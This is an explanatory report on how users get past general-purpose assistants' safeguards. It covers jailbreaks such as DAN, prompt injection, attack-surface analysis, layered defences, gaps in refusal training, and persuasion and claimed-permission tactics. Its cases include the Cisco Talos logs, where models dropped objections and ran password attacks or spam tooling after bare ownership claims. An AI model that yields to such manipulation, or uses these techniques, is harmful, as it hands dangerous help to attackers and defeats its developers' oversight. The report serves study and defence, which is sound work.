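# Safeguarding general-purpose conversational AI against manipulation by its users: attack surface and limits

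## What users do to get past an AI's rules, and what stands in their way

A general-purpose assistant is a conversational AI that a company builds on a large language model and offers for open-ended use. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The same program can draft a letter, correct a spreadsheet or explain a virus. Developers forbid some uses, including help with weapons and malware, and back these rules with safeguards, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit misuse. Some users try to get the forbidden help anyway.

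### One stream of text

When a user sends a message to an assistant, the software combines it with other text before passing it to the model. It typically starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or from a company that has built a product on the model. The user usually does not see these instructions. The software then adds the conversation so far, because the model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, along with the new message and anything that a tool such as web search has brought back. From all of this, the model computes a likely next token (a word or a piece of one), appends it, and repeats until the reply is complete. According to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, the system prompt and the user's input reach the model as a single command, and both have the same format, ordinary language.

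Most software keeps commands and data apart. A well-built database query guarantees that the engine will never run a customer's surname as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such separation and may never get one, because they only predict the next token from the text so far.

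Developers try to teach the model to distinguish instructions from data. They mark where each part of the model's input begins and train the model to rank the parts. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks the system prompt highest, followed by the user, the conversation history and the output of tools. Even with a ranking, a message does not come labelled as an instruction or as data. A request in an email is material to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but it is an instruction if the user told the assistant to do whatever the email asks.

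*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, found that a model trained on examples of conflicting instructions resisted manipulation much better than one that was only told in its system prompt which instructions take priority. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a 99.99% success rate for the model on tests in which users try to override higher-priority instructions. This resistance is very strong, but it is still a learned tendency and can fail.

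Many of the rules that matter most are learned in training rather than written in the system prompt. A model declines to explain how to build a bomb mainly because training encoded that tendency in its parameters. But whether the tendency takes effect in a given conversation depends on all the text in the context, and the user writes much of it.

### Jailbreaks, plain misuse and prompt injection

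A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards and obtain help that the developer meant to block. A narrow jailbreak does this for one or a few requests. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or computer security. The difference matters because a person with a harmful project usually needs dozens of answers, and with narrow jailbreaks they have to keep finding new ones.

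Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak vary. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, counts a technique as universal when the same added text works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the word for a technique that works across an entire class of harmful behaviours. It also adds a "minor" grade, below narrow jailbreaks, for techniques that only unlock requests in Anthropic's "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately blocks so as to miss fewer harmful ones.

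People can disagree about whether something counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of sensitive material that he said he had drawn out of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The company told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, since a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and yield meaningful help. Anthropic's definition is the stricter one, and it is convenient for the company, but it has some merit because shocking output is not necessarily useful.

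Some misuse needs no jailbreak. Much knowledge is dual use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A security team scanning its own code for weaknesses and an intruder scanning someone else's may type the same request. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the difference in riskier security work is who is doing it and under what authority, but neither fact is visible in the text of a request. A user can also divide a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a jailbreak strategy, which is defensible, although each request may break no rule.

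In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, but in prompt injection it is someone else, who hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV to instruct the recruiter's software to approve it. Here the recruiter is both the user and the victim.

The terminology is inconsistent here too. OpenAI calls injection through third-party content, such as a CV, "indirect" prompt injection. It uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's own attempt to override the developer's instructions, which overlaps with jailbreaking. Both problems arise because the model receives instructions and other text in a single stream, but they need different remedies. A designer can limit injection by denying the assistant access to sensitive tools while it handles a stranger's email, but this does nothing to stop a user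 who wants a dangerous answer.

### Four kinds of user

People who try to get past safeguards differ enormously in the resources they can put into it. For most purposes, it is enough to divide them roughly into four groups. The entries below are order-of-magnitude estimates, not measurements.

| Kind of user | Time | Skill | Money | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | Minutes to an hour | None needed | None | One |
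| Motivated novice | Days or weeks | Little knowledge of the subject; borrows other people's prompts | A subscription | One or two |
| Skilled individual | Weeks or months | Expert in the subject, in prompting, or in both | Hundreds or thousands of dollars | Several |
| Organised group | Months | Both kinds of expertise, plus automation | A budget | Dozens or more |

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the best early evidence on how many users are casual and how many are persistent. The study collected jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-collecting websites, and found 803 accounts that had posted at least one. Of these, 632 (about 79%) had posted exactly one, while 28 had kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. Most posters were therefore casual, and a small group did sustained work that everyone else could copy. The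 count is likely to miss people with serious criminal purposes, who have every reason not to publish their prompts.

"Skill" in the table includes both expertise in the harmful subject and expertise in working with language models. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks scores the two separately. A skilled prompter who knows no chemistry may get an answer but be unable to tell whether it is right. A chemist needs less from the model and can ask for it in smaller pieces.

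Bengio and colleagues cite analyses by AI companies indicating that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes how its members choose safeguards partly by considering what the likely attacker can do. A measure that stops nearly all curious users may be worth having even if an organised group can get past it in an afternoon. It is harder to stop a determined user, meaning anyone who keeps trying after a refusal and has time, money, skill or several accounts to help them.

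### The layers a request meets

Developers combine several safeguards, an approach called defence in depth, because they no longer expect one to be enough. The steps below are in a simplified order, and real systems run some of them at the same time.

Account checks come before any check of the request itself. The service may already have a record of whether the user has verified their identity and whether their earlier activity looked suspicious. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses a wider range of security questions from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. Tiered access, by contrast, gives verified users abilities that the public does not have. OpenAI at first gave Astra's advanced security functions only to a small group of testers.

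Next, an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, checks the conversation and blocks or flags harmful content. The exchange can continue after a block. For example, when the classifiers on Fable 5 stop a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

If the request gets through, it reaches the main model, which may itself refuse. In refusal training, developers use examples and feedback to teach the model to decline harmful requests. Some developers also attach a probe, a small classifier that needs little compute and reads the main model's internal activations instead of the text.

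An output classifier then checks the answer. It can catch attacks that the input classifier misses, because a disguised question can still produce a plainly dangerous answer.

The last safeguard is a review of stored activity, hours or weeks after the conversation. Automated systems and human staff search for patterns, and may then warn or ban a user. This is too late to withhold an answer that someone has already read, but it can reveal a project that a user has spread over many conversations, which a check on one message at a time will miss.

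Before a model reaches users, developers can filter dangerous material out of its training data so that the model never learns it. The Frontier Model Forum is cautious about how much filtering can achieve. The biology that helps to design a vaccine overlaps with the biology that helps to modify a pathogen, and a model that lacks both is less useful for medicine.

### Measuring success and error

Evaluations of safeguards typically report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful goals, for which the model gives the forbidden help. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

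Suppose a tester has 50 harmful goals and makes ten attempts at each. Twenty attempts succeed, across 8 different goals. The success rate is 4% per attempt (20 of 500) and 16% per goal (8 of 50). The per-goal rate is closer to what a determined user experiences. The tester also sends 2,000 harmless requests, and the safeguards block 10 of them, a false positive rate of 0.5%. At that rate, a service that handles a million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse 5,000 of them.

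Published figures need careful reading because they depend on how the tests were run. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports 99.79% resistance to indirect prompt injection in the company's own automated tests. On a set of 1,810 attacks selected by the security firm Gray Swan, with 15 attempts allowed per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%. The two tests differed in both their attacks and their counting methods, so the gap has more than one cause, but either number alone would mislead a reader. Results also depend on which safeguards are active, and OpenAI ran the card's jailbreak tests without the classifiers that surround the model in actual use.

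False positives affect ordinary users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced a change that cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The change could help users asking about lab results or symptoms, among others.

### From "Do Anything Now" to layered systems

Users began trading jailbreaks almost as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The most famous family of prompts was called "Do Anything Now", or DAN. CNAS classes the original DAN prompt as universal in the widest sense, because users could put the same text before almost any forbidden question.

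Shen and colleagues identified 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and tested them on six models with questions from 13 forbidden areas. Five prompts succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had stayed online for more than 240 days. The best of three add-on filters lowered the success rate by only about nine percentage points. The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023 was much more resistant. About 71% of the prompts succeeded against it less than a tenth of the time, although modest rewording made the strongest ones work again.

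Most of today's defenses already existed in some form when GPT-4 was released. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview from that period, describes refusal training, input and output filters, warnings and bans. These defenses were weak, and users jailbroke GPT-4 within a day of its release even though OpenAI had spent six months on safety work beforehand.

Afterwards, the main change was in how much effort developers put into each layer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measures this by how long its experts need to get past the safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a fortyfold increase for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every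 system it tested.

The advantage has shifted between attackers and defenders during 2026. In January, according to CNAS, Anthropic reported a defence that had withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses) without yielding a universal jailbreak. Stronger attack methods followed in February, and in April AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in only six hours. In June a disputed jailbreak led to the temporary suspension of Fable 5. By September OpenAI reported that Astra, even without its classifiers, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of security jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

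The DAN prompts no longer represent current attacks or defences. Bengio and colleagues judge that many leading models now resist most of the older techniques, but researchers keep finding new ones. A success rate from 2023 measures how often text that anyone could copy from a forum worked against a single model with little protection. The attackers who matter in 2026 face several layers of protection at once, and often use software to help find a way through.

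## Why a system that can do many things offers more ways in than a narrow one

Security engineers describe how exposed a program is by its attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can put something in or get something out. The idea is older than chatbots, but it helps explain why a general-purpose assistant is harder to protect than a narrow system, which handles a fixed set of tasks or topics and has few or no other abilities to expose.

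### Measuring an attack surface

Michael Howard of Microsoft first used the idea of an attack surface informally, to compare versions of Windows. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) turned it into a procedure that counts three kinds of resource. Methods are the parts of a program's code that take in data from outside or send data out. Channels are the connections an attacker can use, such as a network socket. Untrusted data items are stored data, such as files and cookies, that both the program and the attacker can reach. A configuration file counts because someone who can edit it can influence the program without connecting to it.

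Each resource has a weight, its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. For a method, damage potential depends on the privileges the code runs with, and effort depends on the access rights an attacker must first obtain. Code that runs with full administrator rights and accepts input from anyone therefore has a much higher weight than code that has few privileges and requires a login. Adding up the weights gives separate totals for methods, channels and data.

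A larger total indicates that whatever vulnerabilities exist will probably take less effort to exploit and do more damage. It does not measure how well the code is written, and Manadhata and Wing (2011) point out in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* that a program with a large attack surface may have few vulnerabilities. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System* summarises a formal result that, for the same attacker, a larger surface allows more potential attacks. But a smaller surface is not always safer. For example, *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that uninstalling security software shrinks the surface without necessarily making the machine more secure. The classifiers around an assistant are a similar case, because they too have to read whatever the attacker types.

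Applying the measure to a language model requires a broader definition of damage and also changes what counts as effort. Manadhata and colleagues estimated technical harm to the computer, but an assistant that explains how to make a weapon does not harm its own servers. Anyone with an account can send it a prompt, so access rights matter little and most of an attacker's effort goes into finding wording that works.

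Suppose a bank's website has a chat window that answers general questions and, after a login, looks up balances. On an invented scale of 1 to 5, the general questions score 1 for damage potential and 1 for effort, and the balance look-up scores 3 for each. Dividing damage potential by effort gives 1 for each function, so the total for methods is 2. The bank then puts a large language model behind the general questions, without adding any buttons or connections. Typing into the window still takes an effort of 1, but the damage potential rises to perhaps 4 because the model can write almost anything. The total is now 5.

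### Three systems behind a chat window

Manadhata and Wing use their attack surface measurements only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of one program. A comparison between a simple bank bot and a general-purpose assistant therefore has to be qualitative.

The simplest bot recognises 40 intents, which are categories of request such as "lost card" or "opening hours". It assigns each message to one of them and displays a reply that the bank's staff wrote in advance. If nothing fits, it asks the customer to rephrase. Whatever a user types, the bot can only display one of these 41 prepared texts. Leaving aside ordinary software bugs, a manipulative user can at worst make it display the wrong one.

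A second bank uses a general model and confines it to banking with a system prompt. Customers may not notice the difference until they ask something unexpected. The model can still write poems, code and chemistry explanations, because the prompt discourages the use of these abilities but doesn't remove them. The worst text the underlying model can produce can therefore appear under the bank's logo.

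The third system is an open assistant that accepts files, images and voice, remembers earlier conversations and can use tools.

| System | What an attacker can supply | What the input can affect | Worst output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot with 40 intents | Short text | Which prepared reply appears | A true but irrelevant reply |
| General model confined to banking | Text of any kind | Every word of the reply | A false promise in the bank's name, or dangerous information the model holds |
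| Open assistant with tools | Text, files, images, speech, stored memories, web pages | Replies, later conversations and actions | All of the above, plus actions such as running harmful code or sending private files |

Each extra format gives users another way to make a forbidden request, and the safeguards have to work in all of them. Memory resembles the untrusted data items of the 2007 method, since text from one conversation can affect another. Web pages and files also make prompt injection possible.

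Tools can make exposure grow faster than the number of features. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) proposes a formula for measuring exposure in OpenClaw, an AI agent to which users can add skills. For each point of exposure, it multiplies the probability of a successful attack by the importance of what the attacker reaches, the extra privilege gained and how long the weakness stays open, then adds up the results. Because the factors multiply, a tool that is easy to hijack but reaches nothing important adds little. Wider network access, however, can make an already installed malicious skill more dangerous, because it opens attack paths that depend on both. The paper calls this positive curvature, meaning that exposure grows disproportionately as capability increases.

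The 40-intent bot's narrow range makes it safer but less useful. If a customer has lost a card abroad, has a hotel bill due and wants to know the options, the bot will probably ask them to rephrase. This is why companies started using general models in their chat windows.

### The dealership and the parcel company

In December 2023, users discovered that the website assistant of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, ran on ChatGPT. According to Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*, software engineer Chris White noticed the words "powered by ChatGPT" and tested how general the bot was by asking the least car-related question he could think of. Another user got it to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar and to call this "a legally binding offer", according to the AI Incident Database entry *Chevrolet of Watsonville*.

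Much of the evidence consists of screenshots. The car website The Autopian tried similar chatbots about a day later but could not confirm the earlier behaviour first-hand, because they refused anything that was not about cars. The vendor, Fullpath, seems to have restricted them by then. One advantage of a general model confined to a topic is that the company can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, although somebody usually has to notice the problem first.

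A month later, the parcel company DPD's chatbot swore at a customer and criticised the firm, which disabled part of the service and blamed an error after a system update (Gregory, 2024, *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company*). The bot also wrote a poem about its own shortcomings (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*). A bot limited to prepared replies could not have done this, because nobody at DPD would have written that poem in advance.

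Both cases were mainly embarrassing, but more expensive failures can happen without any manipulation. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and held the company responsible for the information on its website. Companies were still having this sort of trouble in 2026. The University of Sydney (2026) recalled the Air Canada case after an AI agent at the retailer Woolworths rambled to customers about its mother.

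### Keeping a general model on its topic

Instructions alone do poorly at restricting small general models to the tasks a company chooses. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) tested ways to make models perform some tasks and refuse everything else. One experiment allowed the model Mistral-7B six kinds of language task, such as summarising. With only a system prompt, the model refused 42% of forbidden requests of kinds that had not appeared in any training for the experiment. A probe attached to the model rejected 91% of them, but it also rejected 19% of the permitted requests.

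Additional training worked well when the examples of forbidden requests were varied, and less well otherwise. The models in this study had at most about eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with more capable models. They used system prompts to create 21 specialised assistants, including one for a bank, and asked them thousands of factual questions outside their subjects. They also rewrote these questions to look as if they belonged to the assistant's subject. Qwen-3 235B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), refused 99% of the plain off-topic questions but only 29% of the disguised ones. For Llama-3.3 70B, the figures were 70% and 4%.

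The best closed models of the time did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99% of the disguised questions and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95%, but GPT-5 refused only 63%. The paper treats a high score as necessary but not sufficient, even for the strongest models, and shows that further rewriting could still draw flagship models off their subject.

A simple remedy, adding a reminder after each user message to go back to the system prompt, raised Llama's refusal of disguised questions from 4% to 85% with almost no loss on legitimate ones. But the same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reject over 40% of the questions it was supposed to answer, up from about 3%. A company would have to test the remedy on its own model.

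The off-topic questions in this study were harmless. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant which answers them has lost control of its limits and may fail on dangerous requests as well. This is plausible, but the study does not establish it. If a bank assistant's topic restriction fails and it answers chemistry questions, it still has the underlying model's refusal training, which gives it roughly the protection of an open assistant.

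### Why refusal training leaves gaps

In *Jailbroken* (2023), an influential account of why that protection fails, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt identified two failure modes, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but a user can write a prompt for which a refusal would be an unlikely continuation of the text, or would break an instruction that looks harmless in itself. The model may then give the forbidden answer because the other objectives outweigh its training to refuse.

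Wei and colleagues trace this conflict to the training objective. The method used to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, rewards the model for giving answers that people prefer and for continuing to predict ordinary text well, and penalises it for moving too far from the original model. These terms keep the model fluent and useful, but they also make safety one quantity in a sum, so training can sacrifice some safety to score better on the others. A larger model trained in the same way has the same conflict.

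Mismatched generalisation occurs because a model learns its general abilities from an enormous range of text, while developers teach it to refuse with a much smaller set of examples. Suppose a model can work in 50 languages and 10 formats, and there are 100 harmful topics, which makes 50,000 combinations. If all the refusal examples are in plain English, they directly cover only 100 of these. The developer depends on the model to extend what it learned to the rest. It often does, but it may not when a request looks very different from the training examples.

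Each new ability multiplies the combinations that safeguards must cover, which is the most direct way breadth creates exposure. In the 2023 tests, at least one attack worked for each of 32 harmful requests on both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Some attacks failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo only because it could not understand them. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that cannot read a language cannot block a dangerous request written in it.

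Developers have since closed many of the specific gaps, and training models to rank instructions by source helps the models settle some of the conflicts. Coverage is still uneven. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a safety score of 92% on standard tests, 78% on tests in 18 languages and 54% under known jailbreak attacks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 88%, 67% and 41%. The tests used different questions, so language may not account for the whole drop from 92% to 78%.

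New formats are not always the weak point, either. GPT-5.2 scored 97% under attacks that combined text with images, far above its result for text alone. Newer models have replaced both of these since January, but researchers are still studying the underlying mismatch. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes failures to the comparatively limited data used for safety training.

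### What a successful jailbreak yields

Getting past a refusal only helps an attacker if the answer is good. Jailbreaks can make answers worse, because the model has to handle a long or strange prompt as well as the question. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. If it were large, it would protect the public even when other safeguards failed.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured how much capability models lose when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on multiple-choice questions from five scientific benchmarks, mostly about biology. They also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a patient attacker would.

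Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. These losses are relative to each model's original performance, so a fall from 60% to 40% correct counts as a loss of one third. In percentage points, the average losses were 20.4 for Haiku and 7.1 for Opus. Losses were larger on questions that need reasoning than on those that mostly need recall.

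The stronger model loses less performance when jailbroken, which matters because a malicious user can choose which model to attack. With its long reasoning on, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Someone who can jailbreak the better model therefore gains little by using a weaker one that answers without a jailbreak.

Anthropic's biology classifier stopped most of the jailbreaks in the study nearly every time, so they would have achieved little against the full system. A few got through more often, and the strongest did so with almost no loss of quality. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on such a loss when they argue that a model is safe. That seems right for questions with short answers. For longer work, the evidence is thinner and points the other way. In a preliminary test of an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks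 reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%.

A correct answer from a model also does not guarantee a result in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much models help novices with laboratory work. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use routinely. About half the participants had only the internet. The others also had the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off, so the trial approximates what a novice could do after an important layer of protection had failed.

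The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, the task with enough data to check. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not be able to tell.

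This does not prove that the models gave no help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (success became less likely) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before they stopped.

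The result may not carry over to later models. The researchers note that newer systems make fewer errors in the sequence analysis that held participants back, that people are becoming more practised at using AI, and that software can connect a model to tools that automate laboratory work. They warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also tested novices, and an expert is better placed to spot a wrong answer and ask again. On the other hand, it supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, which made the work easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing.

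Tests on a computer are much less reassuring. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This result is compatible with the laboratory trial if beginners struggle mainly with bench work, where written answers help least. But nobody has shown that this obstacle will last. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons. That decision was reasonable given the wide uncertainty in the laboratory trial.

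### Are more capable models easier to break?

The available data do not show that more capable models are easier to jailbreak, although this might be expected if every new ability adds to the attack surface. Davies compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attack in a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan. More capable models were slightly harder to break, but the relationship was weak, with differences in capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

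The off-topic tests by Lei and colleagues also show no consistent link between model size and refusal rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far better than the smaller Flash-Lite at refusing disguised questions, but the small GPT-4o mini refused 93% of them and GPT-5 only 63%. This is partly because GPT-4o mini refused so many questions in general, including about a third of the legitimate ones.

None of this refutes the argument from attack surface, which concerns how much there is to defend and how much damage a break can do, not how well a developer defends it. A correlation across products cannot separate the effect of capability from the effect of safeguards, because the companies with the most capable models tend to be those that can spend the most on safeguards. Their extra spending may be hiding a real disadvantage of capability.

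Comparing different kinds of request within one model is more informative than comparing models, because the model's general capability stays the same. Davies's team found a model that took hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to the developers' decision to concentrate their work on a narrow set of dangerous subjects.

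## How human-like conversation is used against the model

A general-purpose assistant would have a large attack surface even if users could send it only one request at a time. Conversation adds another weakness because the model decides what to do partly by inferring what the user wants, and nearly all its evidence for that inference comes from the user.

A bank bot built to recognise 40 intents gives the same prepared reply to a customer who claims to be the bank's chief executive, flatters it or argues with it for an hour as it gives to anyone else. All three tactics affect a language model's replies. Its training favours replies that people find cooperative, and it tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Because earlier exchanges stay in its input, it may also interpret a request on the tenth turn differently from how it would have on the first.

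The model also has no way to confirm what a user intends and can only estimate it. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) contrasts judging intent, which has no formal definition and no ground truth, with checking a numerical limit, which has a yes-or-no answer.

Users try to influence that estimate by claiming authority or permission, using social persuasion, presenting a request as fiction, and escalating gradually. All four tactics exploit abilities that make an assistant useful, so developers cannot simply remove those abilities.

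### Claimed authority or permission

Much ordinary help depends on taking the user's word. When someone says they have restarted the router, or own the server they want to test, the model usually cannot check, and a careful human with only the conversation to go on couldn't either.

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, published an analysis of how attackers use conversation against AI models, based on prompt logs that users of AI coding tools had left on computers. Most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. Claims to own the target were among the most common approaches. Other users described their work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

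In one case, an operator was building a system to send bulk email to a database of tens of millions of records. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and compared the messages to phishing. The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site. Based on that claim alone, the model reversed its assessment and offered an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies. Another user, who was building a chatbot for fraud, saved a permission in the assistant's memory so that it would apply to every later session.

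The models did not accept every claim. One told a user that testing a company's systems without authorisation was illegal, and asked for a written scope or the address of a bounty programme. But repeating that the work was for a bug bounty was sometimes enough to get the model to continue. With a different operator, the model demanded written authorisation in one conversation but ran password attacks in others after a short claim of ownership.

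The logs show that false claims work against real products, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because they come only from people careless enough to leave them behind and Cisco Talos gives no overall count of requests or refusals. Some of the users were probably honest. One, whom the researchers judged to be a legitimate bug bounty hunter, followed the rules of a real private programme and used a model to compile more than 40 findings. He would lose most of this help if models stopped accepting claims of permission. In a separate newsletter, Talos complains of a "safety penalty" that security teams already face when they use frontier models.

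Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMI*, tested the effect of making a model rely less on what users tell it. They built 2,000 conversations, each with two helpful replies, only one of which depended on an unverifiable claim by the user. From these they learned adjustments to a model's internal activations that make it rely more or less on such claims. They tested the adjustments on six open-weight models, applying them to both user messages and tool output. At the stronger of two settings for reducing this reliance, Llama-3.1 70B's score on a test of harmful tasks fell from 25.5% to 11.2%. Performance on harmless tasks also fell, especially for the Olmo models, though the milder setting reduced it only slightly for most models.

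This adjustment makes a model discount true claims along with false ones. Separate reviewing models have a similar difficulty. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails that approve or block an agent's actions, and found that a second reviewer removed some errors but also rejected valid authorisation.

Models seem more careful when a user claims a special status over the model itself. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five assistants that the user had helped develop them, and none accepted the claim at first. The researchers then asked for a test that would settle the matter. Claude refused to set one, and ChatGPT set one but said the test could not establish identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote a test, graded the answers themselves and accepted the claim, although the conversation contained no outside evidence.

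The user gained little by this. According to Qwen's and Mistral's replies, the new status unlocked nothing, and Llama still refused to reveal keys and other secrets. One reported outcome per model is too few to calculate a failure rate. Abbas and Xu conclude that proof of identity has to come from outside the conversation, such as from an authenticated login.

### Social persuasion

People comply more readily with an expert, a friend or someone they have already said yes to. The psychologist Robert Cialdini sorts such influences into seven principles: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (what other people do) and unity (a shared identity). Cialdini and researchers at the Wharton School tested whether these principles also work on language models.

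Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic. For each persuasion principle, they wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that did not. They ran each version 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations, and had another model judge the replies. GPT-4o mini complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones. When the prompts used commitment, by first getting the model to agree to something milder, it complied with both requests 100% of the time.

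The control prompts make these averages harder to interpret. The lidocaine controls all asked for the same information without the persuasive element, yet compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% depending on the rest of the wording. Incidental wording could evidently matter more than the average persuasive appeal. Meincke and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the principles. When they tested more insults and drugs, the average effect shrank from about 39 percentage points to 28. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only half of the conversations.

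The same group, in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), repeated the experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before they answer. The requests concerned six regulated substances. Across 126,000 conversations, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%, counting partial answers that left out key details as compliance. All seven principles raised compliance on all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Commitment again had the largest effect (from 47% to 83%), while praise had little effect (from 19% to 26%). A single prompt could have a far larger effect than the average, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that one appeal to a family tie raised Haiku's compliance from 6% to 66%.

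The effect is smaller than in 2025 but more convincing, because it appears in models from three companies. The results still do not show how often such models help to make drugs, because the researchers chose substances that the models sometimes, but not always, refused to explain, and tested the smaller models in each company's range.

Newer models also sometimes recognise when a user is trying a persuasion tactic. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that compliance falls sharply when a model detects one, so they had to make their appeals less obvious.

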